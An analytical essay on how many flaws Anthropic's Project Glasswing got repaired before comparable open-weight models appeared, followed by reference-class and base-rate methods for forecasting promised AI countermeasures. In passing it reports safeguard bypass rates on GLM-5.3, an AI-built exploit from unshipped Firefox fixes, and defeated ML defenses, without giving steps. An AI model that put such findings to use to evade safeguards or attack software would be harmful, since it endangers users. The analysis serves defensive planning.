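On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and feared that some of them would not control who used theirs. So it kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By June the project had about 200 partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

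Anthropic expected the partners to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and hoped this would give defenders "a durable advantage". It set no target number of repairs and no deadline for them. It warned that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI models would improve substantially within months. Its one dated promise was to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws defenders had fixed. It published a first update on day 45.

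Anthropic made a wider release depend on safeguards, not on how much defenders had repaired. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released a Mythos-class model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to another model, Opus 4.8. Only selected defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

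### How long the window lasted

August 2026 is a better end date for the defenders' head start than the release of Fable 5, because Fable 5 blocks cyber work. That month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Counting from 7 April, the head start lasted between 116 and 146 days, depending on which day in August GLM-5.3 was released.

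It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scores as well on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On that measure, the window may have lasted somewhat longer.

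Defenders' early access may also have been less exclusive than it looked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer who gives defenders similar early access now should probably plan for a head start of months rather than years.

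### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

Before anyone can write a patch, someone has to find a possible flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers then write, test and ship the patch, and users install it. Anthropic (2026) tracks most of this sequence for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard:

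| Step | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Claude models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report after review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers receive a report directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers respond to the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |
| Users install the patch | Not counted |

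The two kinds of report add up to 5,087. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step", and the counts partly support this, since the outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. Nobody had yet reported many of the flaws the firms confirmed.

Review cannot be the only limit on repair, because most of the reports skipped it. According to dashboard figures copied to an Openwall mailing list (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, the number of reports grew by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532. Maintainers therefore received more than six new reports for every patch they released, and the number of reports without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace of about 23 patches a week, clearing that backlog would take nearly four years, although some of the reports are mistaken and need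 no patch.

Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many are volunteers, and they also receive reports from other researchers who use AI tools. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, said security reports had doubled within a year. Anthropic says its disclosure policy now commits it to trying to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large volumes of findings. More human reviewers would speed up reporting, but many of the extra reports would then wait for maintainers to write patches.

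### Four repair rates from the same data

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it marked only 217 of them as fixed, compared with 629 "patched upstream" on the dashboard. (Upstream means in the original project, before the patch reaches the products and computers that use it.) With two counts of repairs and two counts of flaws, there are four possible rates:

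| Calculation | Repair rate | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| 217 / 37,966 | 0.6% | How much of everything the models flagged can outsiders see marked as fixed? |
| 629 / 37,966 | 1.7% | How much of everything the models flagged has led to a patch? |
| 217 / 5,087 | 4.3% | How many of the reported flaws can outsiders see marked as fixed? |
| 629 / 5,087 | 12.4% | How many of the reported flaws have maintainers patched? |

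The first two rates are fractions of all candidates, many of which are unconfirmed. Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), defines a candidate as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone checks it. Maintainers had not been told about most of the candidates, so they could not have patched them. These two lower rates are useful for judging how far the whole process has got, but they are poor measures of how well maintainers respond.

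The 12.4 percent rate is the best for that purpose, but it includes reports that were only days old on 2 November and reports that no outside firm had reviewed. For the 1,862 flaws that Anthropic reported after review, the upper limit is 34 percent, which assumes that all 629 patches went to those flaws. The same assumption gives an upper limit of 39 percent for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, though this limit could be somewhat higher because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Most of those early reports probably still had no patch, although all of them had passed the usual 90-day deadline, after which a finder may publish the details even if no patch exists.

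### VulnCheck's criticism and the reply to it

The lowest rate, 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, a post of 9 November 2026 by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure". He found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September, while the number of duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,650.

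The 15 new fixes are only those recorded in the ledger. Garrity's own September post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), gave the dashboard's count of upstream patches as 421, so maintainers had released 208 more by 2 November, not 15. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", and the company updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may account for part of the gap.

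Garrity also reads the duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic was holding them back. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own models found twice. The September post's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article of 11 November, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct, but objected to how VulnCheck used them. It pointed to the 629 upstream patches and noted that big companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software without adding to the ledger. It also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a small AI flaw-finding service. Anthropic had not answered a request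 for comment when the trade magazine Infosecurity covered the dispute (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

VulnCheck is on firmer ground about the burden on maintainers. In October Anthropic opened a scanner that projects can request, which leaves the checking to them. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real does not cover such reports, because it refers only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. If 19 of every 34 direct reports were mistaken everywhere, about 1,800 of the 3,225 would not be vulnerabilities, and the repair rate would rise from 12.4 percent to

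629 / (5,087 − 1,800) ≈ 19 percent.

One project is a weak basis for such a correction, and maintainers' time is lost either way.

The models also overrate how dangerous the flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A count of critical and high findings based on Claude's ratings may therefore greatly overstate the amount of serious repair work.

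### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

Anthropic has reported one large set of repairs that the ledger does not include. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That is more flaws than the ledger marks as fixed across all open-source projects.

Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic has not said how many they fixed, and nobody outside the partner companies can check. If they fixed only one in ten, they made over 1,000 repairs, compared with the published count of 629 for open-source projects. Glasswing's total could therefore be several times the published count.

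Companies seem to fix flaws much faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that companies use on their own code, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model, Opus 4.7. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for volunteers. Verifying flaws before reporting them may also help. KIberblick says its staff verified each of the 120 flaws its service reported, and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The sample is very small and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but it suggests that open-source projects can exceed 12.4 percent.

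A program can still have flaws after hundreds have been fixed. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but the earlier search probably missed others.

### From patch to installation

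All 629 patches have reached the "available" stage. Anthropic does not count how many users installed them, and warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organizations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger have no known attacks, so organizations may well treat them as less urgent.

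Browsers do better because they update themselves. Even so, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that, for a set of Firefox fixes, the median gap between Mozilla publishing a fix in its code and releasing it to users was 19 days.

During such a gap, the fix can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and used about $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. They compromised six recent Firefox releases in this way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos once wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Faster patching therefore brings its own risk if installation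 does not speed up too.

By a rough calculation, little of the window was left for finding flaws. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. This is probably optimistic, because an average taken so early can include only the quick repairs. With the three months that Moody's gives for installation, it took about 105 days to get from a report to a protected computer. For users to be safe when GLM-5.3 appeared in August, the deadline for reporting a flaw would have fallen between 18 April and 18 May, depending on the exact release date. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent only 1,596 reports, less than a third of the November total.

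The patch counts point the same way. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, maintainers had patched roughly 421 of the reported open-source flaws at most, and many users would not yet have installed the latest patches. A developer who had assumed in April that four months would be enough to repair most of the flaws Mythos Preview could find in open-source software would have been badly wrong. The head start was long enough for some well-staffed organizations to make hundreds of repairs each, but too short for most volunteer projects to work through their reports. (Landolt and colleagues model how long such a window should last, which also depends on the cost of delaying a release.)

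### Why the counts cannot show how many attacks defenders prevented

Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck tracked and that Anthropic was credited with finding, attackers had exploited only two, or 0.45 percent. One could estimate prevented harm by applying this rate to the 629 patches, which would suggest that Glasswing kept attackers from exploiting about three flaws.

The calculation fails because the two exploited flaws show only what happened with Glasswing in place, not what would have happened without it. Attackers may have ignored the other 440 because they were useless, which would mean the project achieved little, or because defenders patched them in time, which would mean it worked very well. The count is the same in both cases. The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of attacks, since criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of organizations or never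 use it.

Events since August have not settled how much defenders repaired. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous about it. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release could mean that the early repairs worked or that the danger was exaggerated, and the later disclosures could mean that defenders had repaired too little or were now finding flaws faster.

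Another, older doubt is whether such repairs reduce attacks at all. A study by Rescorla, which Landolt and colleagues cite, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If a program has thousands of flaws and defenders fix a few hundred, an attacker may use one of the rest. This matters less if both sides use similar models and tend to find the same flaws, because each repair is then more likely to remove one that an attacker would have found.

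A better estimate would need a comparison group, such as projects that Anthropic could have scanned in April but, by chance, scanned only in the autumn. If attackers had broken into the late group more often, the difference would measure the attacks that early repair prevented. But Anthropic chose projects that much of the internet depends on, and attackers have good reason to target the same ones. Scanned software could therefore suffer more attacks than unscanned software even if the program succeeded.

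## Which past cases should a new promise be compared with?

Suppose a company promises to release a deepfake detector by next June. The detector is a software project, and software projects often run late. The promise is also a voluntary corporate pledge, like a pledge to cut emissions, and the detector is a defense against people who will change their methods to get around it. The promise therefore belongs to three reference classes, each with a different success rate.

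Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. A fifty-year-old with tuberculosis has a much better chance of living another decade if we estimate it from other fifty-year-olds than if we estimate it from other tuberculosis patients. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps when one class lies inside another, but software projects and corporate pledges only overlap, and the overlap may contain very few cases with known outcomes.

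Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency. An expert who is "70 percent confident" that the detector will arrive still needs a reason for the number, and has to decide which past cases are relevant. Hájek proposes making every probability conditional. The detector then has one chance of arriving given that it is a software project and another given that it is a corporate pledge, and the two don't conflict. But a developer still has to decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023) argues that doctors have the same difficulty with a single patient, because they must choose which facts about the patient should determine the estimate.

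### One detector, several success rates

Published figures for the detector's three classes range from 6 to 90 percent:

| Reference class | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| IT projects, Standish Group, 2020 | On time, on budget, with a satisfactory result | 31% |
| IT projects, survey of 193 managers | The manager rates the project above the middle of a seven-point scale | 90% |
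| Companies with emissions targets for 2020 | The company reports meeting its target | 61% |
| Published machine-learning defenses | Independent researchers fail to defeat it | 6% |

The first two rows describe the same kind of project, but agreeing on a class of projects does not settle the rate, because both figures are open to question. Varajão and Trigo carried out the survey in *Assessing IT Project Success* because they doubted the Standish Group's well-known figures, which critics say rest on undisclosed methods. But they asked managers to rate the last project they had completed, so the sample excluded canceled projects and the managers were judging their own work.

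The third row comes from *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* by Lu, Kim and Jiang, who looked for the outcomes of targets set by 1,041 companies. They found that 633 companies had reported success and 88 had failed, but they found no published outcome for the other 320. The success rate is 88 percent if we leave those 320 out and 92 percent if we assume they all met their targets. The last row combines the three re-tests of machine-learning defenses described earlier, in which researchers at least partly defeated 32 of 34 defenses.

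These rates conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of arrival. The record of software projects helps estimate whether the company will build the detector on time. The record of corporate pledges helps estimate whether it will follow through once the publicity has passed, and the record of broken defenses whether the detector will withstand evasion. A scorer can use a different class of past cases for each stage. Averaging the four figures would be a mistake, as would choosing the pledge rate because it looks moderate.

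### How energy researchers adjusted company plans

Energy researchers have a similar problem, because companies announce many more clean-energy plants than they build. Two studies measured how often announced plants had opened and used the results to assess plans for 2030.

In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025) studied plants that use renewable electricity to make hydrogen from water. They tracked 190 projects scheduled to open in 2023 through three yearly editions of an International Energy Agency database, then checked which plants were running. The database listed projects before anyone knew their outcomes, which removes much of the selection bias. By 2021, companies had announced 4.3 gigawatts of new capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 gigawatts (7 percent) opened on time.

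Even this low rate overstates how much of the capacity announced early opened on time. Of the capacity announced by 2021, 86 percent was delayed, 14 percent disappeared from the database, and virtually none opened on schedule. Most of the 0.3 gigawatts therefore seems to have come from projects announced later, when the opening date was closer. The rate also depends on the data and method. For plants due in 2022, Odenweller and Ueckerdt's 2024 preprint gave an on-time rate of 2 percent, but the published paper gives 6 percent.

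Companies had announced 422 gigawatts for 2030. Applying the 7 percent rate would reduce this to about 30 gigawatts. Odenweller and Ueckerdt instead estimated how much more green hydrogen would cost than fossil fuels, and then how much capacity the subsidies announced by governments could support. Without a price on carbon emissions, they estimated 61 gigawatts, with a range of 32 to 106. This is about twice the first figure, but both are a small fraction of what companies had announced.

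Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, applied past failure rates to current plans. Carbon capture plants remove carbon dioxide from the exhaust of factories and power stations so that it can be stored underground. Kazlou and colleagues built a database of commercial projects going back to 1972 and divided the capacity of the failed projects by the capacity of all the planned ones, which gave a failure rate of 88 percent. In a post about the study, Kazlou pointed out that plans for 2030 look promising, but that plans looked just as promising in 2010.

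About 0.035 billion metric tons of yearly capacity was already operating, and companies planned another 0.30 billion. With the historical failure rate, capacity in 2030 would be

0.035 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.07 billion metric tons a year.

Kazlou and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other classes:

| Reference class | Failure rate | Capacity in 2030, billion metric tons a year |
|---|---:|---:|
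| All past carbon capture projects | 88% | 0.07 |
| Past carbon capture projects, weighted to match the industries in current plans | 76% | 0.11 |
| US nuclear power plants, 1972–1982 | 45% | 0.20 |

They weighted the projects by industry because power station projects, over 90 percent of which had failed, dominated the earlier plans but make up less of the current ones. For industries with fewer than five past projects, they used the overall failure rate of 88 percent. They chose nuclear power as an optimistic comparison because its plants were also large, complex and dependent on government policy, but the technology was more mature. As an upper limit, they assumed that companies would double their plans by 2025 and that only 45 percent of the plans would fail, which gives 0.37 billion metric tons.

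The two studies define failure differently. A hydrogen plant that opens a year late counts as a failure in the study with the 7 percent figure, while the 88 percent figure covers projects that companies never completed. A developer needs both kinds of figure because a late defense still protects people for part of the time.

Neither rate can be used as the success rate of AI countermeasures. A carbon capture project takes about five years from announcement to completion and may need pipelines and storage sites. A company can write a detector in months and copy it at almost no cost, so the energy rates probably understate the chance that someone will build it. They also provide no evidence about evasion, because a hydrogen plant doesn't have to work against people trying to defeat it. The motives for making promises are probably similar in one respect, though. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest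 that some companies announce plants to attract attention or subsidies, and an AI company may also benefit from a promise before it has delivered anything.

### Features that make past cases comparable

A better reference class for AI countermeasures would contain past cases that resemble them in the features that affect whether a defense arrives. Five features seem useful, though the evidence for them varies.

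The number of organizations that must act matters because any one of them can delay the rest. An email provider can deploy a spam filter alone, but a label on an AI-made video requires the AI company to mark the file and the platform to read the mark. Single-party governments in Sweden kept more of their pledges than a coalition did, and companies patched flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers patched the ones Anthropic reported. Hydrogen plants also need buyers, and many projects have none. These comparisons are fairly good evidence, but each has other possible explanations. Volunteer maintainers, for instance, have less money than companies as well as less control.

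A legal requirement should help at the stages where a company might otherwise hold back a finished tool, though the evidence for this is thin. The clearest example is OpenAI's text watermark, which existed for about four years before European law led the company to release it. Hydrogen subsidies may be another example. Successful bids in a European auction were €0.37 to €0.48 per kilogram, while all bids in a similar British auction were equivalent to €9.40. Odenweller and Ueckerdt think that EU quotas for green hydrogen may explain part of the gap, because they give producers a more certain market.

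If a working prototype exists, the company has already solved some of the technical problem. The best evidence on whether this makes delay less likely comes from a related feature, how far a project has advanced. None of the hydrogen projects without a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023. But of the capacity that did have a decision or was under construction in 2022, only 8 percent opened on schedule. An early stage was therefore a strong sign of delay, but reaching a later one gave little assurance of opening on time. Most of the eight misuse and moderation cases also had working prototypes, including Apple's image matching, which never reached customers.

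Predictions also become more accurate as a project progresses. Kula, Greuter and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects using Delay Patterns*, used records of 4,040 software projects at the Dutch bank ING. They divided each project into ten stages and updated their forecast after each one. On average, the error in the predicted delay fell from about 19 percent of the project's length to 4 percent. They left out projects that the bank had not completed, so their model cannot predict whether the bank will abandon a project.

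The evidence is strongest for the effect of an adapting opponent. Once a defense works, attackers have a reason to look for a way around it, so its performance on the first day is a poor guide to how well it will work later. The 32 defeated defenses are direct evidence of this, as is the steep fall in detection of OpenAI's watermark after editing. PhotoDNA has lasted despite opponents, but its task is unusually narrow. The presence of an adapting opponent should matter a lot when estimating how effective a countermeasure will be, but little when estimating whether a company will ship it.

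There is only weak evidence that companies are more likely to keep measurable promises. Measurability could help because a company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) describe the opposite concern about long-term net-zero targets, which are highly visible but hard to verify soon, so some companies may adopt them mainly as symbols. Yet the emissions targets for 2020 had a number and a date, and 31 percent of the companies still published no outcome. Lu and colleagues found no press release from any of the 88 companies that failed and no significant stock market reaction. It is still worth recording whether a promise was measurable, because the success rate for vague promises depends heavily on who scores them.

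### Close matches or more cases

Each feature we add to the definition of the class makes the past cases more similar to the new promise but leaves fewer of them. Five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If we sorted the eight misuse and moderation cases this way, at least 24 combinations would be empty.

Whether a small class is better depends on how misleading the large one is. Suppose a scorer can use 400 past promises of many kinds, whose true success rate is 20 percentage points away from that of promises like the new one. Ten closer cases have a true rate only 5 points away. When a rate is near 50 percent, the typical sampling error for n cases is √(0.25/n), or 2.5 points for 400 cases and 15.8 points for ten. Combining the two sources of error gives

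400 mixed cases: √(20² + 2.5²) ≈ 20 points

10 close cases: √(5² + 15.8²) ≈ 17 points.

The ten close cases do slightly better. If there were only four, their sampling error would be 25 points and their total error about 25.5, so the mixed cases would be the better choice. More cases reduce the sampling error but not the mismatch, so a list of 40,000 mixed promises would still be about 20 points off.

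In practice nobody knows the size of the mismatch, because measuring it would require many close cases. Kazlou and colleagues' minimum of five projects is a simple way to handle this, but it ignores a class with four cases and fully counts one with five. Partial pooling avoids this jump by moving a small class's rate toward that of a larger one.

A scorer should choose the features before looking at the rates. Otherwise, someone who wants to release a model can keep narrowing the class until it contains no failures, for example by counting only detectors from large companies with a prototype and a legal deadline. Each restriction sounds reasonable, and a critic could use equally reasonable ones to remove the successes.

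### Reporting several classes

The safest practice is to publish the result for each plausible class of past cases, along with the class's definition and size. Kazlou and colleagues did this with their three failure rates instead of averaging them. A reader who thinks nuclear power is a bad comparison can ignore that rate. If every class leads to the same release decision, there is no need to settle which class is best.

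When a decision needs one number, the scorer has to weight the classes. Freitas-Groff does this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for a much more speculative question, the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. His classes include the effect of newly intelligent species on other animals, other possible causes of extinction, and serious defects in consumer products. He starts with equal weights, then lowers them for classes that largely overlap and occasionally raises the weight of a class when the case for it is especially strong. He gives the most weight to the class of newly intelligent species.

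Here is how the same rules might work for the detector, with invented rates that all measure whether a defense was effective by its due date:

| Reference class | Success rate | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Detectors facing adapting opponents | 20% | 2 | Closest match |
| Voluntary pledges by technology companies | 50% | 0.5 | Overlaps with the next class |
| Voluntary pledges by AI companies | 60% | 0.5 | Overlaps with the previous class |

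The weighted average is

(2 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60) / 3 ≈ 32 percent.

Equal weights would give 43 percent, partly because they count the record of corporate pledges twice. The report should give the 32 percent figure with the range of 20 to 60 percent, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the weights.

The kind of average can matter too. Freitas-Groff also calculates a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds for each class instead of adding the probabilities. For the detector, this gives 30 percent, close to the ordinary average of 32. For extinction within 50 years, the ordinary average is about 4 percent but the geometric mean is about 0.03 percent, because some of his classes give probabilities thousands of times smaller than others, which pulls the geometric mean down. Success rates for countermeasures will rarely differ that much, unless a class has no successes.

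Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In the detector example, anyone who expects better than even odds has to treat the detector mainly as a pledge by an AI company and give little weight to its opponents, which is a specific claim that others can dispute.

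### Are AI risks too new for a reference class?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using past cases to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They argue that a rate from past cases is reliable only if similar processes produced those cases and the new one. Car insurers can rely on past accidents for this reason, while political events are harder to match. Extinction caused by AI, they argue, is so unlike anything before it that no set of past cases is useful for comparison. They specifically reject comparisons with animal extinctions, which are central to Freitas-Groff's estimate.

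The lack of a reference class is a weaker objection to forecasting promised countermeasures than to forecasting human extinction. If it were equally strong, most of the work of collecting past cases would be pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a class as "a matter of degree, not kind", and a promised detector is much less unusual than human extinction. Technology companies have been promising, delaying, shipping and withdrawing defenses for decades, and the incentives and organizations involved have changed much less than the AI models.

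The outcomes of promises can also correct a bad estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor show how hard such correction is for rare events. In their example, two forecasters differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling which is better from their records would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule. Success rates for countermeasures are seldom that low, and the promises come due within months or years. Thirty resolved promises would usually be enough to tell a 20 percent success rate from a 60 percent one.

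The objection is more convincing for the last stage of arrival, effectiveness. Predicting whether a company will ship a detector by June is a familiar problem, but old tests may be a poor guide to whether the detector will catch videos from a model with abilities that no earlier model had. A scorer could reasonably trust past cases on availability but give a very wide range for effectiveness.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, but think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A developer could therefore use a rough base rate in its own release decision, but a regulator that imposed the same rate on every developer would need to give a stronger justification for its choice of past cases.

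### Does faster AI make old rates obsolete?

A more practical objection is that AI now helps people write detectors, find flaws and repair software. Defenders had no such help in 2018 or even 2023, which is a good reason to doubt older success rates for the "built" stage. Mozilla, for example, fixed far more Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview than with an older model.

Faster building does not by itself speed up adoption, though. Suppose a defense normally takes six months to build and test, and another six to reach most of the people who need it. If AI makes building and testing five times faster, the total falls from 12 months to

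6/5 + 6 = 7.2 months.

The defense arrives 40 percent sooner, not 80 percent. Even if building took no time, people would still wait six months.

Project Glasswing fits this pattern, since faster discovery mostly gave volunteers more flaws to patch. OpenAI's watermark is a clearer example, because its delay had little to do with programming. Hydrogen plants have a physical version of the same problem. Factories can mass-produce the core of the machine that splits water, but the rest of the plant is complex and often custom-built, so making cores faster does not necessarily mean the plant will open on time.

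Faster development may also fail to make countermeasures arrive on time more often, because companies can promise earlier dates. If a company expects AI to halve its development time and halves its deadline too, it will be late about as often as before. Kula and colleagues cite average overruns of 30 to 40 percent for software projects, despite decades of improvement in programming tools. AI also helps attackers, as the GLM-5.3 test on Firefox showed, so a defender who moves twice as fast gains little if the attacker does the same.

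The objection is strongest when a single organization controls every step. A company that runs its own email service can write a better filter with AI and switch it on for everyone the same day. The old rates may already be too pessimistic for such cases, so a scorer could give recent cases more weight. The rates should probably change more slowly for defenses that depend on many organizations.

Comparing new promises with the older cases could prove too cautious. The most direct evidence would be a shorter gap between "available" and "widely used" for promises made since 2026 than for similar promises made before 2023, measured with the same cut-offs. For software repair, the number of reported flaws without a patch would have to fall even as new reports arrived, and installation would have to take days or weeks instead of the usual three months. AI agents that test and install patches without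 waiting for staff could plausibly achieve this. For labels on AI-made video, most large platforms would have to recognize a new generator's files within weeks of its release. If defenses were also holding up against attackers who use current models, there would be good reason to stop using the older cases.

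## How is a rate calculated from few and unfinished cases?

A scorer can calculate a base rate from the chosen past cases by dividing the successes by the total. With only a dozen cases, this rate is imprecise, and the single figure doesn't show how imprecise. The scorer must also decide how to count promises whose outcomes are still unknown. The calculations below all use one invented set of 12 promises by companies to make a countermeasure available within 12 months. Of the 12 countermeasures, 3 arrived on time.

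### From a raw rate to a range

The raw rate is 3/12, or 25 percent. If none of the promises had arrived, it would be zero, as if such promises could never come true. In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this problem with his rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the count:

(3 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 4/14 ≈ 29 percent.

Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, so no arrivals in 12 promises gives a rate of 1/14, or about 7 percent. Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. The rule suits a scorer who knows only that such promises sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

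A scorer who knows more can use the beta-binomial estimate,

(s + a) / (n + a + b),

where s is the number of successes in n cases. The numbers a and b work like extra successes and failures, and they represent what the scorer believed before seeing the data. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior. Laplace's rule is the version with a = 1 and b = 1.

The same numbers give a range. A curve called the beta distribution, with parameters s + a and n − s + b, describes how plausible each possible success rate is. With Laplace's prior the parameters are 4 and 10. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5 percent of the curve leaves a 90 percent interval from 11 to 49 percent. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 4, 10) gives the lower end.)

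Other priors change the answer a lot:

| Starting belief | a and b | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Laplace's rule | 1 and 1 | 29% | 11–49% |
| Skeptical: about 1 promise in 10 arrives on time | 1 and 9 | 18% | 7–33% |
| Hopeful: about 8 in 10 arrive on time | 8 and 2 | 50% | 33–67% |

The skeptic and the optimist are 32 points apart because each has added ten imaginary cases to only 12 real ones. Their intervals are also narrower than Laplace's, although neither has collected more evidence. If 30 of 120 promises had arrived on time, the same two priors would give 24 and 29 percent. A scorer should therefore publish the prior with the result. If changing the prior would change a release decision, there are too few cases to settle it.

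The formula many people would use from introductory statistics is unreliable with so few cases. For a 90 percent interval, it takes the observed rate p plus or minus 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4 to 46 percent for the 12 promises. If none had arrived, the interval would have zero width, as if the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results from AI evaluations, where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 results, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend either the beta method or the Wilson interval, another standard formula, which gives 10 to 49 percent here.

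### When one pledge produces several promises

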